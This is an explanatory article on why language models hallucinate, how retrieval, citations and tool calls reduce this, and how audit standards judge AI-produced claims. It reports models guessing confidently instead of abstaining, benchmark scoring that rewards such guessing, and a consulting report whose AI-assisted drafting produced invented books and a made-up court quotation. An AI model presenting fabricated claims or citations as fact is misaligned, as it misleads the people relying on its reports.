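# Retrieval, citations and tool calls as remedies for AI hallucination, and their limits for audit-grade reporting

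## Why models hallucinate and how outside sources are meant to help

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that reads as fact but is false or has no support in the available sources. The term applies mostly to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model may invent a court case or misstate a figure from a document it has just received. The main remedies give the model outside documents to answer from and access to software such as databases and calculators. Developers also make models cite their sources, and they check the finished text.

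How well these remedies work matters most when other people have to rely on the result. The large accounting firm EY uses language models in its services, and Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues warn in *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization* that even minor inaccuracies in an audit report or tax guidance can have financial and regulatory consequences. Such work must be verifiable as well as correct. Professional standards don't define "audit-grade", but the term is useful shorthand for a claim that an independent reviewer can trace to preserved evidence, judge and repeat.

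### How a language model writes

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. A thousand-word answer takes more than a thousand rounds.

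The scores depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Developers set them in pretraining by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights until its probabilities fit that text well. The model learns recurring patterns strongly, so after "The capital of France is", it gives nearly all the probability to "Paris". When a model answers from its weights alone, it looks nothing up, and because the weights are not a list of facts with sources, there is no ready way to tell which document a statement came from.

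Models are less reliable on facts that few documents mention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The model had learned the form of a birthday in pretraining but not Kalai's date, and the loop produces a next token either way. It produces "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens likely enough.

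### Why training leaves models guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof goes by way of a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The two abilities are then tied together by an inequality:

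error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total frequency in the training text. For birthdays, both subtracted terms are small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

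How many facts a model gets wrong depends on how often those facts appear in its training text. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so the model can learn it only if the text includes it. Statisticians have long used the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample misses, and the same reasoning applies here. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining.

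This does not make hallucination unavoidable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that always answers "I don't know" never errs, although it is useless as a model of language. Pretraining is also followed by post-training, in which developers refine the model for use and could in principle teach it to decline whenever it is unsure.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, which rewards guessing. If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better however small p is. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain, and developers who tune for such tests will tend to produce models that guess. If a test also took away a point for each wrong answer, a guess would earn p − (1 − p), or 2p −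 1, on average, which is positive only if the model is more likely right than wrong.

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may also encourage hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters' preference for confident, fluent prose can earn a fabrication more reward than an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The effect presumably depends largely on which falsehoods raters can recognise.

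Some theorists are more pessimistic and argue that no amount of training could be enough. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. It contrasts this with the finding that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that their confidence tracks how often they are right. The calibration finding seems more useful in practice, because the proof gives no error rate for the questions people actually ask, while a model with a usable signal of its own uncertainty could abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

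### What the guessing rates count

The firm Artificial Analysis measures this willingness to guess with a test called AA-Omniscience. The original version has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The model gets no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

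A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying the model is not certain counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partially correct and not attempted answers.

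Leading models differ widely in how often they guess wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra.

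GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer to fewer than 25 in a hundred questions. It ranks above Gemini 4 Carbon for accuracy, and Carbon is right on 58% of the questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra fails to answer correctly on fewer than 42 in a hundred. The 59% is the share of those failures that are wrong answers, not the share of all questions.

A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows more. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Fable therefore gives wrong answers to about 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it doesn't answer correctly, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Gemini 4 Argon gets about 48 in a hundred right and 2 wrong, and leaves the other 50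 unanswered or half answered. Argon is safer for someone who cannot check the answers, though someone who can may well prefer Fable.

These numbers also change when the test is revised. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon in September, before an October revision removed questions that had become too easy. Only rates from the same version of the test can be compared. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. Such a large drop with so little new knowledge fits the view that models guess in large part because of how they are trained. On the revised set, GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did, so guessing can also increase again in later models.

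### Truth and support

A closed-book test can check a model's statements for factuality, which is whether they are true. Giving the model documents makes it possible to also check for faithfulness, which is whether the documents support the statements, even if the documents are wrong.

Suppose a company has 412 employees and a head office in Leeds. Its draft annual report gives the right city but misprints the headcount as 421. Someone asks a model to summarise the report.

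| Statement in the summary | True of the company? | Supported by the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| "The head office is in Leeds." | Yes | Yes |
| "The company dates from 1998." | Yes | No: the draft omits the founding year |
| "The company employs 421 people." | No | Yes |
| "The company has a branch in Madrid." | No | No |

A casual reader would object only to the two false statements, but a reviewer would also object to the founding year, because nothing in the file supports it. The headcount is a problem for any method that relies on documents, because the model reported its source correctly and the figure is still wrong. Writing that follows the source more faithfully cannot fix this error, so somebody has to compare the draft with the payroll.

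A model's answer can be unfaithful to its source even when the model has been given the right page, because the patterns in its weights still influence every token. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a passage about the Paris 2024 games, where the model's memory favours "Tokyo" over the city in the text.

Many papers instead divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they don't all define the terms the same way. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt. Shoeibi and colleagues call an error extrinsic if it contradicts the user's document, and intrinsic if it comes from the model's learned knowledge.

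AA-Omniscience supplies no documents, so its rates are weak evidence of how a model performs when it has them. How often a model guesses from memory may not predict how accurately it reads a table or copies a figure from a page. The rates are still somewhat relevant when a search finds nothing, since a model inclined to guess may then answer from memory. A model's knowledge also affects how well it searches. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that does not recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve useless pages.

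### From fetching sources to keeping a record

The idea of connecting a language model to a search engine predates the current assistants. In *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues with introducing RAG. The system in that paper paired a text generator with a searchable index of Wikipedia. ReAct (Yao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking up a page. Toolformer (Schick and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to insert requests to a calculator, a search engine and other software into its own text.

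The first step in producing a report with these methods is to fetch sources. In basic RAG, software divides a collection of documents into passages, searches for those relevant to the question and places the best ones in the model's input. The model still writes token by token with the same weights, but its probabilities now also depend on the retrieved passages. If the input includes a page with Kalai's birthday, the model can read the date there instead of recalling it, and the right date becomes by far the most likely continuation, even if the training text never mentioned it. The collection can also supply facts newer than the training text without retraining the model.

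A model can still hallucinate when it answers from retrieved passages. The search may return passages that are irrelevant or that conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, and Dong and colleagues state that RAG reduces hallucination without eliminating it. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues also covers models with search. When the passages do not settle a question, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

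The next step is to keep the model to its sources. Developers can instruct it to answer only from the supplied passages, train it to do so, or adjust token probabilities as it writes. Zhang and colleagues use the third method, raising the scores of tokens that appear in the supplied text. Developers can also have the model cite a source for each claim so that a reader can look it up. But the model generates the citations too, so they can be as wrong as any other sentence it writes.

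Some claims don't appear in any document and have to be calculated. For these, the model makes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software. To find a growth rate, it might send two revenue figures and a formula to a calculator. The calculator returns the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the sentence. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend calculators and database queries as the main defence against invented or miscalculated figures. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the model still chooses which figures to send and how to word the sentence.

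An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and chooses its own tool calls. It might search, read the results, find that a figure is missing and search again with different words. In deep research systems, such as those sold by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, one or more agents work for minutes or hours to produce a long report with citations. These systems suit questions that no single search can answer, but the many extra steps create more chances for error, and an early mistake can misdirect later searches.

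Once a draft exists, a checking stage can split it into separate claims and compare each with its source. The checker is often another language model, so it can be wrong too. The last step is to keep a record of the searches, the passages they returned, the tool results and the versions of everything involved. The record does not make the claims more accurate, but without it a reviewer a year later may be unable to repeat the same search on the same material, because web pages change and vendors replace their models, sometimes within weeks.

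## What audit-grade reporting requires

Auditors have long had rules on what counts as evidence and what they must keep on file. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules for audits of listed companies. Many other countries use or adapt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). Both sets of rules cover any information an auditor relies on, including text that a language model wrote, though neither is specific to language models.

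### What counts as evidence

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, audit evidence is all the information an auditor uses to reach an opinion, including information that contradicts what the company's managers claim. The evidence must be "sufficient" in quantity and "appropriate" in quality. Auditors need more of it when the risk of a serious error is higher, but a large amount of poor evidence does not make up for a lack of good evidence. If an auditor asks three language models for the Leeds company's headcount, and all three read the draft report that misprints 412 as 421, all three will probably answer 421, and the auditor will still have only one source, which is wrong.

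Appropriate evidence is both relevant and reliable. Relevance depends on how the evidence bears on the point the auditor is testing. A stock count in June is weak evidence of the stock a company held in December. Relevance also depends on where the test starts. An auditor who starts from the company's list of debts and traces each one to an invoice can find debts the company has overstated. To find debts missing from the list, the auditor has to start from something else, such as the payments the company made after the year end. Checking the citations in an AI-written report has the same limitation, because the check starts from the claims in the report and so can't find what the report left out.

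The reliability of audit evidence depends on where it comes from and how the auditor gets it. The PCAOB generally ranks knowledgeable outside sources above sources inside the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents above copies. The reliability of a scanned or converted file depends on the controls over the conversion. This matters for retrieval systems because they often search text extracted from a PDF rather than the PDF itself. If the extraction moves a figure into the wrong column or drops the brackets that mark a loss, a model can quote its input exactly and still misreport the accounts.

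When two pieces of evidence disagree, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the disagreement, and then consider how it affects the rest of the audit. A language model given two conflicting passages may report only one, and a reader who sees only the finished sentence won't know that the other exists.

The current text of AS 1105 applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the Federal Register (2024), so it first covers the 2026 accounts of companies that use the calendar year. Auditors had been making more use of software to analyse data, and the PCAOB revised the standard to reduce the chance that they would sign an opinion without enough evidence. The international standard on evidence, ISA 500, also requires sufficient appropriate evidence, and auditors who use information from the company must consider whether it is accurate,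 complete and detailed enough for the purpose.

### What has to be on file

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires that an "experienced auditor" with no previous connection to the work be able to understand, from the audit file alone, what the auditors did, when and how extensively they did it, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. An experienced auditor is someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. The file must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates.

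If an auditor tests a sample of sales invoices, the audit file can identify them by source and selection rule, for example every 40th invoice in the October to December sales journal, starting with number 452. For significant contracts, the file should include copies or extracts. Auditors also have to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant matters and record how they dealt with it. If someone later finds a gap in the file, an auditor's spoken explanation is not enough to fill it.

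Once the auditor releases the report, the firm has 14 days to assemble the final file. A recent amendment cut this limit from 45 days, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firm must then keep the file for at least seven years. It may add documents, with a date, a name and a reason, but it may not delete any. Two paragraphs of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* change on 15 December 2026, but the amended standard keeps all of these rules.

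Under ISA 230, the international equivalent, the imagined reader is the same experienced auditor. The time requirements are looser. Firms ordinarily have 60 days to assemble the file and then keep it for at least five years.

A folder of saved chatbot conversations would not meet either standard by itself. It might record the prompts and responses, but the experienced auditor would also need to know the purpose of the exercise, which documents the answers are based on, and what the audit team concluded from them.

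### Six tests for a claim

Auditing standards apply to whole audits. Because a hallucination affects a particular claim, the table below adapts the standards into six tests that a reviewer can apply to one claim at a time.

| Test | What a reviewer must be able to establish | Main basis in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved source | Which source the claim rests on, and what that source contained in the version used | AS 1215: identify the items inspected, copy significant contracts, delete nothing from the final file |
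| Support | The source backs the claim as worded | AS 1105: evidence must support the conclusion |
| Reliability and relevance | The source is trustworthy and bears on this point | AS 1105: the definition of appropriate evidence |
| Repeatability | Another competent person can follow the same steps to the same result | AS 1105: recalculation and reperformance; AS 1215: the experienced auditor |
| Completeness | No omission would change how a reader understands the claim | AS 1105: the completeness of accounts; AS 1215: contradictory information |
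| Accountability | A named person answers for the claim | AS 1215: who did the work, who reviewed it and when |

Suppose an AI system finds 50 injuries for 2024 and 40 for 2025 in a company's injury log, then writes "Workplace injuries fell by 20% in 2025" in the company's report.

The log keeps changing because some injuries are recorded late. By March it lists 43 injuries for 2025. A reviewer who opens it then will calculate a fall of 14% and will be unable to tell whether the report was wrong or the log has changed. A saved copy of the log as the system read it would show which, so the source has to be preserved as well as named.

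The saved log supports the claim if it lists 50 and 40 injuries. A link to the company's safety policy would not support the claim, although the policy is on the right subject and a hurried reader might accept the link.

A log can support a claim and still be poor evidence. For example, the site managers who fill it in may have bonuses that depend on low numbers. Claims records from the company's insurer would then be a useful independent check. Even an accurate log might be weak evidence about the whole company if it covers only the Leeds site.

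To repeat the work, a reviewer needs a record of how the system got from the log to 20%. The record should include the calculation, (50 − 40) / 50, and, if the log also lists near misses, the rule for excluding them. A second run of the language model may well word the sentence differently, but the count and the percentage should be the same. This test is a little stricter than the standards. AS 1215 requires that another auditor can understand the work, while reperformance, the independent repetition of a procedure, is one of several methods an auditor may choose. The stricter test seems right for AI systems because a model's description of its own steps may not match what it did.

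Now suppose the log covers only employees, and injuries among contractors rose from 10 to 25. Total injuries then rose from 60 to 65, or about 8%. The report still misleads its readers, even though the log was preserved and the count and percentage are correct. A checker that compares the sentence with its source could easily miss this, because the contractors' injuries are in a different file.

Finally, somebody has to take responsibility for the sentence. The head of safety, for example, might review it on a given date and sign it off. Auditors attach names to pieces of work rather than to sentences, so one name could reasonably cover a whole page of claims, provided that person reviewed them. How many errors a reviewer will catch is a separate question.

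### Materiality

No report can include everything, so the completeness test covers only material omissions. American auditors use the US Supreme Court's definition of "material", from a 1976 case on what companies must tell shareholders. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the total mix of information available. Under the international standards, similarly, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions people make based on the accounts.

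Auditors usually start with a numerical threshold, commonly 5% of profit before tax, which is £500,000 for a company with a profit of £10 million. A single error of £200,000 falls below that threshold, but three such errors in the same direction total £600,000 and exceed it, so auditors keep a running list of the errors they find. The SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on the percentage alone, because a small error can matter a great deal if, for example, it lets a company meet a loan condition that it would otherwise have broken.

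For claims in words there is often no figure to take 5% of, so materiality depends on what readers will do with the claim. The missing contractors are material because counting them turns a fall in injuries into a rise. Hardly anyone would care if the report had rounded 19.6% to 20%. An invented source is harder to classify because the claim it accompanies may be true and minor, but a reader who discovers the invention has good reason to doubt the other citations. An auditor would probably treat it as a sign that the company's checks are weak and look harder at everything else.

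Materiality also determines which claims to check most carefully. The headline profit figure in an AI-written report needs much closer checking than the year the company was founded. Someone who knows the readers and their decisions has to make that judgement. A model can flag claims that look important, but it may lack relevant information, such as the company's upcoming loan renegotiation.

### Why an average score does not settle a claim

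Vendors and researchers mostly describe AI systems by average accuracy. If a system gets 98% of its claims right, a report with 200 claims will contain four errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that the report has none is 0.98 to the power of 200, or just under 2%. A reader can't tell from the accuracy score which claims are wrong or whether any of the errors is material.

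The score also doesn't show whether a particular claim passes any of the six tests. It doesn't identify the claim's source or show that the source supports the claim, that the source is reliable, that a reviewer could repeat the steps, or that the report has left out nothing important. The system's performance on other sentences also doesn't make anyone responsible for this claim.

Auditors also rely on averages when they test a sample of invoices and draw conclusions about the rest, and they may test a company's controls over its data instead of checking all of the data. An AI system's error rate is likewise useful for deciding how much checking its output needs. But a sample supports a conclusion only about the population it came from, and benchmark questions usually aren't drawn from the company's report. Even when an auditor picks out items from the population being audited, such as the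 largest or most suspicious, the PCAOB does not allow the results to be projected onto the whole. A random sample of claims from the report itself would be much better evidence about that report, although it would still leave the unsampled claims unchecked.

Making evidence easier to trace also does not necessarily make answers more accurate. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) tested several ways of retrieving evidence for 145 questions about company filings. An ordinary keyword search was practically tied on accuracy with a system built on a graph, a network of linked facts in which every piece of evidence could be traced through a page and a filing to a company. With each retrieval method, the model answered only 10–12% of the questions correctly, compared with 4% when it had no documents.

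The graph system cited sources better than keyword search did, though accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer it. It scored 0.515 against 0.463 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cited sources that were right with the share of right sources that were cited. The two keyword-based methods in the test took 17% and 20% of their evidence from companies other than the one in the question. The graph system took none from other companies because its rules excluded them.

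The experiment also shows that a complete trail does not prove an answer correct. Every item of evidence that Lunyakin's system selected had a full record of where it came from, yet roughly nine in ten answers were not correct. The trail does make it easier for a reviewer to spot a wrong answer. The small advantage in citations comes from a proof of concept with low accuracy throughout, so it may not carry over to stronger systems.

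### Who is using the AI

The standards apply differently depending on whether a company uses AI to write a report that will go to an auditor, or the auditor uses AI to gather evidence.

A company's managers are responsible for the figures and statements in its report, no matter who or what drafted them. The auditor tests the company's information, either by checking its accuracy and completeness or by testing the controls meant to ensure them. If a model drafted the note on debts, the auditor does not have to work out how the model produced the wording. It is usually more useful to compare the note with the loan agreements and confirm the balances with the bank.

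The auditor's job is harder when the company uses AI to process documents from outside. Suppose the company receives 3,000 supplier invoices, has a model extract the amounts into a spreadsheet, and gives the auditor the spreadsheet. The invoices come from independent suppliers, but the auditor has only the company's processed version. Under the amended AS 1105, the PCAOB expects the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor then has to test either whether the company changed the information or the controls over how it was handled. The auditor could start by comparing a sample of rows with the original invoices.

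When the auditor uses AI, its output becomes part of the audit work, including any mistakes. Suppose a model reads 800 leases and reports that 12 contain an unusual termination clause. The audit file should enable an experienced auditor to understand which leases the model read, what it looked for, and how the team checked the result. The team also needs some evidence about the other 788, because an overlooked clause leaves no citation to check. Language models may also make it practical to test every item in a population instead of a sample when the items are contracts or other documents that older software couldn't read well. AS 1105 gives automation as one reason to test every item.

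Asking a chatbot about the company provides weaker evidence than either kind of work. The PCAOB does not accept answers from a company's own staff as sufficient evidence by themselves for an important assertion, even though staff have first-hand knowledge. An unsupported answer from a model, which has no such knowledge, can hardly be stronger evidence.

In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published guidance that works through a hypothetical AI tool for auditors and explains what they should document about such tools. The regulator also reviewed how the six largest UK firms approve new audit technology, and found that they were not formally measuring its effect on audit quality. A firm that doesn't measure this may know that its staff use a tool often without knowing whether it helps them find errors.

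In the United States, firms as a whole will soon bear more of this responsibility. QC 1000, a new PCAOB standard on how firms manage the quality of their work, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The board amended it in September to reduce compliance costs but kept the date, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026).

### Bank guidance on models

Work on auditable AI in finance also draws on banking rules, particularly the model risk guidance that US regulators issued in 2011. Lunyakin cites its principles that banks should document models well enough for an independent person to understand them, and that objective reviewers should be able to challenge the results. Those principles are sensible, but the guidance no longer applies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the Office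 of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own version the same day.

The OCC's replacement guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The guidance is also not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A bank that uses a language model to write reports therefore can't cite it as the standard its system meets.

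The OCC returned to the subject in November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. One of the framework's sixteen components is documentation and auditability. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that a bank's inventory of AI systems may record their ownership and provenance, and that internal reports may name accountable owners. The law firm notes that these considerations for examiners create no new requirements for banks.

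The framework's approach to risk is close to the auditor's idea of materiality. The OCC (2026) bases the level of control on what could go wrong, not on how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The advanced model would presumably need tighter control if its drafts went into published accounts. The OCC also disclosed that it used AI to prepare the framework and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content. The disclosure is helpful, but an auditor would want the person's name and the date.

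### Published failures

The best-known failure at a large accounting firm involved Deloitte's Australian business. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid it about A$440,000 to review a system that automates penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by a law professor at his own university. That book and other works cited in the report did not exist, and the report included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

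Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version that removed the invented material and added a disclosure that the work had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. The conclusions may be sound despite the false footnotes, but the invented sources gave readers no reason to believe them.

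In June and August 2026, fabricated material was also found in publications by KPMG and PwC. All of these were advisory or promotional reports, not audit opinions, and the firms did not have to prepare them under AS 1105 or ISA 500. The cases do not establish that any audit opinion relied on invented evidence, but they do show that an accounting firm's name on a report does not guarantee that someone has checked its sources.

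The cases are also poor evidence about retrieval, because a false citation in the finished text doesn't show whether retrieval failed or was never used. A model can invent a book whether it answers from memory or has just searched the web, and a person can introduce errors while editing. The model Deloitte named in its disclosure can run with or without a search tool. In Deloitte's case, a simple search of a library catalogue would have been enough to show that the book wasn't there.

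## Retrieving source documents

RAG software has to find the few passages that answer a question among thousands or millions, which is harder than looking up a title in a library catalogue. The model can't use a passage the search misses, and it may rely on a wrong one the search returns.

### Splitting and indexing

Software first splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, because a whole annual report covers too many subjects to match one question well and may not fit in the model's input.

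Where the software cuts a document matters most for tables. Suppose the Leeds company's accounts list its loans in a long table with "£ thousands" at the top and columns for 2025 and 2024. If the software cuts the table in half, the second passage might contain the row "Term loan 4,200 3,900" with no units or years. A model that receives only this passage could report a loan of £4,200 instead of £4.2 million, and its citation would still lead to the right page.

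One precaution is to repeat a table's column headings in every passage that contains part of the table. Joren, Zhang and colleagues did this when they prepared web pages for the experiments in *Sufficient Context* (2024), and they also put each table's title directly before it. Lunyakin had a related problem with FinQA, a set of financial questions. His passages did not match the table rows that the calculations needed, and he left those results out of his main findings.

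The software then builds an index so that it doesn't have to read every passage for every question. For keyword search, the index lists the passages in which each word appears. For search by meaning, it stores a list of numbers for each passage. If a document changes, the index still holds the old text until someone rebuilds it.

### Scoring passages by keyword

The best-known keyword method is BM25, short for "Best Match 25". It gives each passage d a score for a question Q by adding up a contribution from every word q in the question:

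score(Q, d) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

Here f(q, d) is the number of times the word appears in the passage, |d| is the length of the passage in words, and avgdl is the average length of all passages. The developer chooses k₁ and b. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives 1.5 and 0.75 as typical values. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight:

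IDF(q) = log[(N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) + 1]

N is the number of passages in the collection and n(q) is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 passages, a word that appears in 10 of them has a weight of about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and a word that appears in 900 has a weight of about 0.1. A match on a rare word such as "headcount" therefore counts far more than a match on a common word such as "company".

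The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and length. With the typical settings and a passage of average length, one appearance of a word multiplies its weight by 1, two appearances by 1.43 and ten by 2.17. The multiplier can't exceed 2.5, so a passage can't reach the top of the ranking just by repeating a word. In a passage twice the average length, the multiplier for one appearance is only 0.69, because long passages are more likely to contain any given word by chance.

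BM25 works well for names, product codes and clause numbers, and a reviewer can recalculate a score by hand. Its main weakness is that it matches words rather than meanings, so a search for "headcount" gives a score of zero to the sentence "The company employs 412 people."

### Scoring passages by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a piece of text. A neural network produces it, and training pushes the network to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The software computes an embedding for the question, compares it with the stored embedding of each passage, and returns the closest ones. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

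cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With a good embedding model, "headcount" and "employs 412 people" should score fairly high.

The drawback is that texts with similar meanings can differ in the one detail that matters. "Revenue rose in 2024" and "Revenue rose in 2025" will usually have very similar embeddings, though only the second helps with a question about 2025.

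BM25 sometimes works better than embeddings, which are newer. *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mala, Gezici and Giannotti) compared five methods on about 90,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer draws on two Wikipedia paragraphs. It scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing the right paragraphs nearer the top of the first ten results. BM25 scored 0.36 and the three embedding models scored between 0.24 and 0.29. SPLADE, which extends keyword search by adding related words, scored highest at 0.38. Crowd workers wrote the questions with the paragraphs in front of them, so the questions may share more words with the paragraphs than usual, which would favour keyword methods.

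### Combining, reranking and filling the input

Since the two approaches miss different things, many systems run both. Their scores are on different scales, so a common way to merge the two lists is by rank alone. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each passage the sum of 1 / (ε + rank) over the lists, where ε is a constant, often 60. A passage that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. A passage that comes third in both scores 2/63, or 0.0317, so it ranks higher.

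A reranker then reorders the leading candidates. BM25 and embeddings rely on an index built before the question was asked, whereas a reranker is a model that reads the question and a passage together, so it can pick up finer differences between them. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so systems usually apply it to a few dozen candidates.

Finally, the software combines the question and the top passages into one input, usually with an instruction to answer only from those passages. Including more passages makes it more likely that the right one is there, but also adds irrelevant text. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions that the passages could answer, while going on to 10,000 added almost nothing. Even when retrieval finds a good passage, the model may not use it.

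### How misses compound

Many questions can only be answered from more than one passage. Suppose someone asks how the Leeds company's revenue changed over three years, and each year's figure is in a different annual report. If the search finds each passage with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With five passages, this falls to 59%. To find all three 90% of the time, the search would have to find each one about 96.5% of the time.

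Misses are rarely independent. If all three reports use the word "turnover", a keyword search for "revenue" may miss all of them. In the extreme case, where the search finds either everything or nothing, it finds all three passages 90% of the time, and a calculation that assumes independence underestimates that chance.

A single search may not be enough when one passage is needed to find the next. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of a question about the specifications of the server used in "Project X". The project's documents mention only a server ID, and the specifications are in another database under that ID. A search using the words of the original question will probably miss the specifications.

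Rashtchian and Juan describe a Google product that checks whether the passages it finds answer every part of the question and, if not, searches again for what is missing. It correctly answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions, even though it also had to choose which of four document collections to search. Both work at Google, and a language model graded the answers, but the result suggests that repeated searching can recover much of what a single search misses.

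### When the passages do not settle the question

The check in Google's product uses an idea from Joren and colleagues, who call a set of passages "sufficient" for a question if someone could construct a plausible answer from the information in them. This is stricter than relevance. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's Room 404 gave the "page not found" error its name. A passage that explains what a 404 error is would be highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention CERN.

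Sufficient passages can still be wrong. The Leeds company's misprinted draft report, for example, is sufficient for a question about headcount. The definition has to allow this because a system answering a question does not already have the true answer to check the passages against.

Joren and colleagues used 115 difficult, hand-labelled questions to study what models do with insufficient passages. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

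| Model | Wrong with sufficient passages | Wrong with insufficient passages | Abstained with insufficient passages | Correct with insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
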